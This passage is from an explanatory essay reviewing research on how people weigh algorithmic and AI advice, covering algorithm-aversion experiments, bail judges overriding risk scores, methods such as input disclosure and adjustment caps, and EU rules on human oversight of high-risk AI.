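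Four of the five studies randomly assigned participants to one of four groups for a practice stage. One group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, another made its own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the stage. In the remaining study, everyone did both. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. The person's forecasts were the participant's own in four studies and a stranger's in one.

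People's forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's in the business school task, and 90 to 97 percent more in the airline task. Of the 741 participants who saw both the model's record and a person's, 610 saw the model do better. Yet in every study that made the comparison, participants who had seen both records were less likely to bet on the model than those who had not seen it perform. This was true even among those who had seen the model do better in three of the four studies, while in the fourth the difference for that group could have been chance. Seeing a person's larger mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on that person.

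Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves, and people managed about 2. But participants who had seen both records still expected 16 exact answers from the model and only 9 from themselves, so many of those who chose their own forecasts did so even though they expected the model to do better. People who were equally confident in both mostly chose the human. The mistake was not very expensive, since choosing their own forecasts lowered participants' average bonus from $1.78 to $1.38 in the first business school study.

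These studies compare people who had seen a model's mistakes with people who hadn't. They don't compare a better model with a worse one. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so an upgrade would cause the same aversion only if people saw more of the new model's mistakes than they had seen of the old one's, perhaps because the company started publishing forecasts next to results.

The size of the reaction in the two tasks is also somewhat reassuring, because people reacted less where the model had the larger lead. Judging from the reported test statistics, seeing both records lowered the share who bet on the model by roughly 40 percentage points in the first business school study and 24 in the last. In the airline studies, where the model's error was about half that of the human forecasts, the drop was only about 13 to 15 points. But the airline participants were also online workers rather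 than visitors to a university laboratory, and they bet on one forecast instead of ten.

Later experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggest how upgrading a model might backfire. According to Chicago Booth, their business school, people have a diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12. People therefore like a forecaster who might be exactly right, even at the risk of a bad miss.

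Suppose an old model is exactly right half the time and off by 20 the other half, while a new one is always off by 8. The new model has a lower average error (8 instead of 10) and a lower mean squared error (64 instead of 200). But if people's displeasure grows with the square root of the error, it averages 2.2 with the old model and 2.8 with the new one, so people who judge the models by their displeasure would prefer the old one.

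In one of these experiments, participants chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. As the task became more uncertain, the algorithm's chance of a perfect prediction fell, and people became more likely to choose their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. In the crowd-counting experiments by Bogert and colleagues, by contrast, people gave an algorithm more weight on the harder photographs. Those participants could average their own estimate with the algorithm's instead of having to pick one. It may also matter that someone could count the crowd in a photograph, whereas nobody can yet know next quarter's demand.

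### More weight for algorithms, except from experts

In the 2015 studies, participants who had seen no results preferred the model or were indifferent, although Logg and colleagues note that other researchers often cite those studies as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. They gave the estimate a weight of 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when told it came from other people. The man weighed 164 pounds, so relying more on the estimate made their answers more accurate.

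In another experiment, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone a track record. Among people choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88 percent bet on the algorithm, as did 66 percent of those choosing between it and their own estimate.

Logg and colleagues asked 70 American national security professionals and 301 online workers to make one weight estimate and three forecasts, and gave them advice after each. Unlike the online workers, the professionals gave all advice little weight, whether it was said to come from an algorithm or from people. When the advice was said to come from an algorithm, the professionals' final forecasts were less accurate than those of the online workers.

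Logg and colleagues measured that loss of accuracy on three events, scoring forecasts by squared error from 0 (perfect) to 2. The advice gave a 20 percent chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016 (it didn't), a 12 percent chance of sanctions over a cyber attack (they came two days before the deadline), and a 54 percent chance that Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017 (it did). The advice scored 0.08, 1.55 and 0.42, an average of 0.68. Someone who answered 50 percent to all three questions would have scored 0.5, which is better. With three other events, the professionals might have been more accurate for staying closer to their own forecasts.

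A more recent experiment found no aversion. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked 349 people in Britain to judge whether five answers to economics questions were correct, and paid them 50 pence for each right judgement. Everyone saw the same answers, but some people were told that economists had written them, some that AI chatbots had, and a control group was told nothing about the source. The stated source made no significant difference, whether the questions had a mathematical answer or required judgement.

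The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each labelled group had fewer than 70 people, and the equivalence test on the mathematical questions ruled out only differences larger than 0.75 answers out of five. Participants also had no answer of their own to defend and got no feedback until the end. In the earlier studies, people relied less on algorithms when they had made their own estimate or had seen the algorithm make mistakes.

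Professionals who receive an improved model at work usually have both, along with the expertise that made the security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study resist advice. For example, Zara's managers overrode the software in 39 to 54 percent of their decisions in 2010, though old habits may explain this just as well as aversion does.

### When the accuracy of the advice varies

Few experiments vary the quality of the advice to test whether people give better advice more weight. Another test by Logg and colleagues, with 671 people, comes close. Some participants received the estimate of one person drawn at random from a pool of 314, while others received the estimate of an algorithm that used all 314. On average, participants gave the single person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34.

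If the participants were no better at the task than the people in the pool, the best weight on a single person's estimate was 0.5. If the algorithm simply averaged the pool, the best weight on its estimate was 314/315, because a participant's own guess deserved no more influence than any of the others. Participants did give the far better advice more weight, but the increase was only 0.10, so they left most of the improvement unused. Some of the increase may be a preference for algorithms, because the label changed along with the quality of the advice. The small increase fits the earlier research in which weights depended only weakly on how informative the algorithm was.

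In an experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), cited by Antoniou, information about an algorithm's performance made participants more willing to rely on it, although they still used it too little. Kovach and colleagues found no such increase in their age experiment, perhaps because the information hardly changed participants' beliefs.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which a less accurate AI helped people more than some more accurate ones did. The 110 participants answered questions alone, then saw an AI's advice and answered again. Four groups had AIs that were right 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. These groups' final accuracy ranged from 67 to 78 percent, and was higher when the AI's confidence was more informative. A fifth group had an AI that was right only 55 percent of the time, and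 it also reached 78 percent.

People who were right 57 percent of the time alone reached 78 percent with an AI that was right 55 percent of the time, though each group had only 21 to 23 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. To see how such an AI could help this much, suppose it is confident exactly when it is right. Someone who follows it in those 55 percent of cases, and is right in 57 percent of the others, would be right about 81 percent of the time. A company that replaced such a model with a more accurate one whose confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right could make its staff less accurate, even if they had no aversion to algorithms.

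### Accuracy with and without the model

Experiments that report accuracy for people alone, people with the model, and the model alone show how much of the available gain people obtain. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI was right about 76 percent of the time. Participants then answered difficult questions, saw the AI's answer to each, and could change their own. The table compares the results with those of *Beyond Accuracy* and the age experiment.

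| Experiment | People alone | People with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | 37.0% | 49.8% | about 76% |
| Age experiment | 61.8% | 66.2% | 76.3% |
| *Beyond Accuracy*, lowest result with a 66% AI | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| *Beyond Accuracy*, 55% AI | 57% | 78% | 55% |

In the first two rows, people obtained about a third of what they would have gained by copying the AI. In the first experiment, each extra point of confidence people had in their own answer lowered their odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42 percent. These participants had answered nearly two thirds of the questions wrongly, so holding on to a confident answer was sensible only if their confidence was a good sign of being right.

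Other experiments found no gain. The online workers who saw COMPAS scores were no more accurate than those who didn't, although COMPAS itself was right 65 percent of the time. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested AI predictions with professional radiologists. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, the predictions did not make correct decisions more likely on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information.

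The absence of a gain doesn't by itself show aversion, because people can also lose accuracy by following bad advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 items on which the model's confidence was low. People who saw the model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. Seeing the answers made people much more accurate on the items the model had right, but brought no meaningful gain on the rest. Giving the model more weight on every item would probably have helped where it was right and hurt where it was wrong, since people who rejected its wrong suggestions were right more often than those who adopted them.

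*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports a second experiment from 2026, in which people relied on a model's predictions more often when an explanation came with them but did not become more accurate. Much of the increase in reliance came from cases in which the prediction was wrong.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten older datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, containing over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. The AI was right in 77 percent of cases. It contradicted people's first answers in about 34 of every 100 cases, and was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34 percent of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80 percent of those where it was wrong.

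In 100 cases, people with the AI's advice corrected about 7 mistakes and gave up about 3 right answers. This left them with 4 or 5 more correct answers than if they had ignored the AI, and 3 or 4 fewer than if they had always followed it. Comparing the accuracy of all advised and unadvised people gives a smaller benefit, about 3 percentage points. These are averages, and in some datasets people with advice did better than the AI alone.

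People were capable of judging at least some of the missed corrections correctly. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer gave the same answer as the AI 71 percent of the time. The people who rejected correct advice had already committed to a wrong answer, which suggests that attachment to their own judgement mattered at least as much as the adviser being a machine. This remains uncertain because no group received the same advice from a human.

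Berger and colleagues also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues for the claim that AI advice tends to improve people's decisions. That can be true even if people regularly do worse than the AI alone. For example, the planner with a weight of 0.5 beats her own unaided forecasts but not the new model.

### Bail judges who override

The evidence from bail courts is about how judges using a model compare with the model alone. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. They overrode 12 percent of the algorithm's recommendations to release a defendant and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain one, or 18 percent of all recommendations.

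A judge may override an algorithm because she forecasts differently or because she is more lenient. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct rate of the 80 with the lowest risk scores. She detained some of those 80, so nobody knows whether they would have committed misconduct if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and other judges released similar defendants, so the researchers could extrapolate from those judges' results.

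At the same release rate, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. These overrides are easier to call mistakes than the ones in Virginia, because the law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Virginia judges could reasonably depart from a risk score because a sentence also depends on culpability.

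All the judges in the study had the algorithm, so the study doesn't show that they would have done better without it. The 10 percent who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the study also doesn't show that the worse judges trusted it less. The better judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the others gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

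For the planner, this would mean that two people with the same average weight can get very different results, depending on which forecasts they change. A rule that reduced overrides would raise average accuracy in this court, but it would also remove the best judges' good overrides.

### Why users may never learn that the model is better

Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan show in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023) why experience may not correct the weight people give a machine's advice, even if they have no prejudice against machines. In their mathematical model, a person supervises a machine through a series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She tries to make the best choice for each patient, and finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts.

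Suppose the machine recommends biopsies for 100 patients. The doctor agrees in 70 cases and performs the biopsies. In the other 30, her own examination suggests the lesion is harmless, so she overrules the machine and never gets a laboratory result. If the machine's advantage is detecting cancers she can't see, most of the evidence for it is in those 30 cases, and she could work with the machine for years without learning much about them.

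De Véricourt and Gurkan identify conditions under which a professional hesitates forever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. She can also wrongly conclude that the machine is better than she is. ESMT Berlin (2023) presented the work as an alternative to the usual explanation that people override algorithms because they distrust them. The result comes from a theoretical model in which professionals never perform an extra biopsy just to test the machine.

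Bail judges face the same obstacle with some of their overrides. A judge who overrides the algorithm to release someone can find out if that person misses a court date. If she overrides it to detain someone, she can't find out whether the detention was unnecessary, because a detained person has no chance to miss court.

If a hospital replaces its machine with a better one, the doctor may have no reason to change how much she relies on it. In the planner's example, this would mean keeping a weight of 0.6 and getting 100, when a weight of 0.8 would give 80. The planner can learn about the improvement more easily than the doctor, because actual sales figures arrive whatever she forecasts, and her company can show her how often the new model was more accurate than she was. But that record would also show her every mistake the model made, and in the 2015 studies people who saw such a record became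 less willing to bet on the model, even when it had been more accurate.

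## What helps people depart from the score when the model is wrong?

If the planner learns that her company's new model is better and gives it more weight, most of her forecasts will improve, except when she knows something important that the model doesn't use. She needs to depart further from the model in those cases and less in the others. A measure that only makes her trust the model more or less across the board reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

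The larger of the two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues tried several time limits and displays. Collins points out that whenever one of these made people less likely to follow the AI's wrong predictions, it also made them less likely to follow its correct ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The written warning about COMPAS scores had a similar weakness, because it gave workers a reason to doubt the scores but no way to tell which ones to doubt.

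### The same weight in every case

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe one cause of the problem, which they call naive advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using a nearly constant weight whether or not they have useful information that the algorithm lacks. They therefore stay too close to the algorithm's prediction when they have such information and too far from it when they don't.

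Suppose the planner underestimates ordinary weekly sales of a product by 20 units, while the model gets them right. In the second week, she knows that an advertising campaign, which the model doesn't account for, will add 40 units. She gives the model a weight of 0.5 in both weeks.

| | Ordinary week | Campaign week |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Her own forecast | 80 | 120 |
| Final forecast | 90 | 110 |
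| Actual sales | 100 | 140 |
| Error | 10 | 30 |

She should have copied the model in the ordinary week and raised its forecast by 40 in the campaign week. Changing the weight she gives the model doesn't help, because her errors for the two weeks add up to 40 at any weight between 0 and 1. At 0.8 they are 4 and 36, and at 0.2 they are 16 and 24. No weight in that range gives the right answer for the campaign week, because her own forecast and the model's are both below 140.

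In symbols, let M be the model's forecast, u her error about ordinary sales and p the effect of what only she knows. Her own forecast is M + u + p, and averaging it with the model's gives

F = M + (1 − w)(u + p)

Raising w removes more of her error but also more of her knowledge. She would do better to leave u out altogether and forecast M + p.

In an online experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give the algorithm's predictions the same weight for every product, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

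A second experiment tested feature transparency, which means showing people which inputs the algorithm uses, without necessarily explaining how it combines them. This reduced prediction error by 25 percent, because participants became better at judging when and how to depart from the algorithm. If the planner sees that the inputs include past sales and the season but not advertising, she knows that the forecast leaves out the campaign. She also knows not to lower the forecast for a slow month, because it already reflects the season.

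In a third experiment, the researchers tried to get participants to stop averaging and to use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the score. Prediction error fell by 34 percent.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes a related change, in which a company asks its staff how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information the algorithm doesn't use, instead of asking them for a full forecast. The paper proves, in simplified mathematical models, that this makes predictions more accurate when people's judgements contain random error. In the example, the planner's mistake about ordinary sales would do no harm because the company wouldn't ask her about them.

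The method depends on how well people judge the effect of what they know. If the planner thinks the campaign will add 90 units instead of 40, adding them to the model's forecast gives 190, which is 50 too high. Her own forecast would be 170, and averaging it with the model's would give 135, only 5 below actual sales. Sales planners have a record of adjusting upwards too optimistically, so a company would need to check past adjustments against results.

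### Letting people change the forecast

A company may first have to deal with staff who refuse to use the model at all. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model more readily if they could modify its forecasts. In their first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test. They learned that a statistical model used the same nine facts about each student that they would see, and that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

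Among participants who had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own, 32 percent chose the model's. The share was 76 percent among those who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent among those who could change 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount.

Another study, with 816 online workers, varied the size of the permitted adjustment.

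| Largest adjustment allowed (percentiles) | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 | 71% | 5.00 |

About as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its number by at most 2 as when they could adjust it by up to 10. People used only about half to two thirds of the adjustment they were allowed. The groups that could adjust the number made smaller errors than the group that couldn't, mainly because fewer of their members had rejected the model.

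The adjustments themselves did not improve accuracy. Collins reanalysed the laboratory study's data for people who had chosen the model. Those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles ended up about as accurate as the unadjusted model, while those who could change 10 forecasts freely made them worse on average. Giving people control therefore helped only by getting them to accept the model.

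But these participants had little chance to improve on the model. They had only the same nine facts as it did, so the best policy was probably to leave almost every forecast unchanged. The experiment therefore shows how to overcome a refusal to use a model, but not whether people with information the model lacks would change the right forecasts.

Another group in the laboratory study saw every forecast and could use it as they liked. Their answers were on average 8.2 percentiles from the model's, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing the model. Seeing the forecasts thus cut this distance by about 56 percent, close to the half found in many other experiments. No one in this group had an average error above 28 percentiles, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that anchoring on the model prevented very large errors.

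Letting people modify a model's forecasts may also help them keep using it after it errs. In a final study, 818 workers made ten forecasts with the model, saw how they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to modify the forecasts were more satisfied, more tolerant of errors and more likely to choose the model again. This partly addresses the concern that publishing a model's record would discourage people from using it.

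### Showing how the model works

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a different task and added an explanation of the model. Their 280 online participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, from the weather, the time and the type of day. The average was 190 bicycles, and the model's average error was about 80. The model's forecast was the sum of six effects, one for each input, so the researchers could draw a curve for each, such as one showing how predicted rentals changed with temperature. Half of the participants saw these curves before the task.

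Being able to adjust the model's forecasts again made people clearly more likely to choose it. Of those who could adjust the forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 percent chose the model, compared with 51.1 percent of those who had to take them unchanged. Among people given this choice, the curves made almost no difference (63.9 percent chose the model with them and 60.2 percent without). Average error across the whole experiment was 109 with the curves and 116 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably.

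This result may differ from the 25 percent reduction that Balakrishnan and colleagues found because participants in the two experiments knew different things and were told different things about the model. The bicycle participants had the same six inputs as the model, so learning how it used them couldn't reveal that anything was missing. In the demand experiments, people had information that the algorithm lacked, and a list of its inputs helped them see what that was. The apartment experiments fit this explanation. A message about an apartment's odd layout helped people notice that the model had overpriced it, but seeing the formula didn't.

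Bohlen and colleagues also report that 68 participants beat the model, and that 67 of them had access to its predictions. They take this as a sign that people can correct a model's shortcomings. But about 165 participants could both see and change the predictions, so roughly 41 percent of them beat the model. Over only 20 forecasts, people who made small random changes to the predictions would beat the model a little less than half the time.

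### Limiting the size of changes

Since people accept a model almost as readily with a small allowance as with a large one, an employer might cap the size of changes. Dietvorst and colleagues compared this with capping their number in a study in which 1,040 online workers ranked American states by airline passengers. People who could change any forecast by up to 5 ranks were slightly more accurate than those who had to take or leave the model, though the difference could have been chance. People who could change ten forecasts without limit were no more accurate than the take-it-or-leave-it group, although far more of them had chosen the model. (This was partly because those who turned the model down in that group forecast unusually badly alone.)

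Evidence is mixed on whether capping people's adjustments works better than letting them adjust freely. In the final study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could adjust by a limited amount performed better in the long run than people who could adjust freely. In the bicycle experiment, average error was 109.5 with a 50-bicycle cap and 100.0 with no cap, but the difference was not significant.

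The bicycle comparison is unfair to the cap because 23 of the 88 people in the capped group chose not to use the model, while everyone in the free group saw its forecasts. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that the model's error was 80, as participants were told, and that people who turned it down were equally inaccurate in the capped and take-it-or-leave-it groups. Those who used the model under the cap then had an average error of about 85, compared with 100 in the free group. They may have been more careful to begin with, so this is only weak evidence in favour of caps.

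A cap limits good changes as well as bad ones. With a limit of 10 units, the planner in the earlier example would forecast 90 in the ordinary week and 110 in the campaign week, as she did at a weight of 0.5. If she learned to add 40 for the campaign, the cap would hold her forecast at 110 and add 30 units to her error. Caps suit work in which people rarely know more than the model, as in these experiments. For other work, a company could let staff exceed the limit when they can name information the model lacks, but none of these studies tested such a rule.

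### Estimating before seeing the score

Another common proposal is that people should commit to their own estimate before they see the model's number. *Bias by Necessity* gives this some support. On average, people got 68 percent of the way from the anchor to the right answer if they read the background first, and 51 percent if they saw the anchor first. The result needs some caution, because the paper reports a standardised effect of 0.52 while its means and spreads imply about 0.8, and the preregistered plan is available only on request. Participants who read the background first also didn't have to write down an estimate before seeing the anchor.

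Older experiments on advice from other people suggest, though, that anchoring less on a good score can reduce accuracy. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) compared people who could form an opinion before seeing others' opinions with "blindfolded" participants who couldn't. In all three studies, the blindfolded participants gave more accurate final estimates. They weighed the opinions they saw evenly, whereas people who could form their own opinion first held on to it. The blindfolded participants were also less confident and didn't realise they had an advantage.

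In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, confident people tended to keep their first answers, which points to the same drawback. The tendency held even after the researchers accounted for whether each answer was right, so confidence reduced switching more than accuracy justified. But the researchers did this analysis after the fact, on only 206 answers from 27 people. The experiment also had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so it doesn't show what effect answering first had.

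Estimating first therefore seems to lower the weight people put on the model whether or not its number is useful. It also gives employers the initial estimates they need to calculate weights of advice and find out whose departures improve accuracy. Employers could collect these estimates on a sample of cases. In everyday use, they could ask people only about information the model lacks, so that people don't have a complete estimate of their own to defend.

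### Signals that differ from case to case

People with no private information may still be able to depart from the score selectively if the screen shows which predictions are less reliable. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several aids of this kind. When people saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, their reliance more closely matched whether the AI was right. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence made no significant difference, and neither did written explanations. Showing the AI's confidence presumably helps only if that confidence is informative, as it was for the inaccurate but helpful AI in *Beyond Accuracy*.

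An AI can also display its intermediate steps and let people check each one. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), this helped on difficult tasks where the AI's advice was misleading, particularly when people explicitly considered the steps. But some people made mistakes while checking and then relied too little on sound advice.

### What European law asks of the person who decides

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output (automation bias). The article has no equivalent clause about relying too little on the output.

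These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

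The experiments give little reason to think that awareness of automation bias is enough. Someone who knows that people over-rely on scores may give less weight to all scores, including the good ones. The duty to explain a system's limitations looks more promising, at least if providers meet it by listing what the system uses and what it leaves out. That kind of disclosure helped in the demand experiments.

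Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor assessment of the applicant. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. Otherwise, applicants would have had no effective protection, since the lender made the decision but only the agency could explain the score.

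The ruling sets no percentage for when a lender draws strongly on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. Less extreme cases will be harder to judge, because a lender can agree with a score without drawing on it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a study in which judges followed the recommendations of an American pretrial risk tool 70 percent of the time. It also cites a 2019 laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The settings differ, but both figures could be true of the same people, since they might have agreed with most of the advice before seeing it. Measuring how strongly a lender draws on a score would require knowing what it would have decided if the same file had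 a different score.

The law and the experiments also conflict when a loan officer has only an accurate score and the data behind it. She should usually follow the score, but then her involvement adds nothing that a court could count as independent judgement. She can add something when she learns facts that the score omits. Where the regulation allows automated decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, it also gives that person the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. An applicant who explains that an old debt was someone else's gives the officer private information that justifies departing from the score. She may still not depart far enough if she habitually gives the score the same weight.

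The experiments on input disclosure, adjustable forecasts and caps don't settle this, because they involved online workers and laboratory participants whose forecasts affected nobody else. Trials at work may also mislead, because how often someone sees a score may change how they respond to it, as Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, for example, a single judge saw a risk score only in even-numbered cases. In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge follows the score only if she has seen it in more than a certain share of her cases. If that share is 60 percent, a trial that shows the score in half of her cases will find no effect, even though she would follow it every time if the court showed it in all of them.

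A full rollout could also make judges respond less to the tool. In Raji and Liu's other models, a judge responds less as high-risk warnings become more frequent or as she sees more of the tool's errors, and a full rollout brings more of both. These are mathematical models, explored with simulations based on the Dane County data, and they don't establish how real judges behave. Researchers could test them by randomly assigning judges to see the score in all, some or none of their cases, but few studies of decision aids have randomised by decision-maker.
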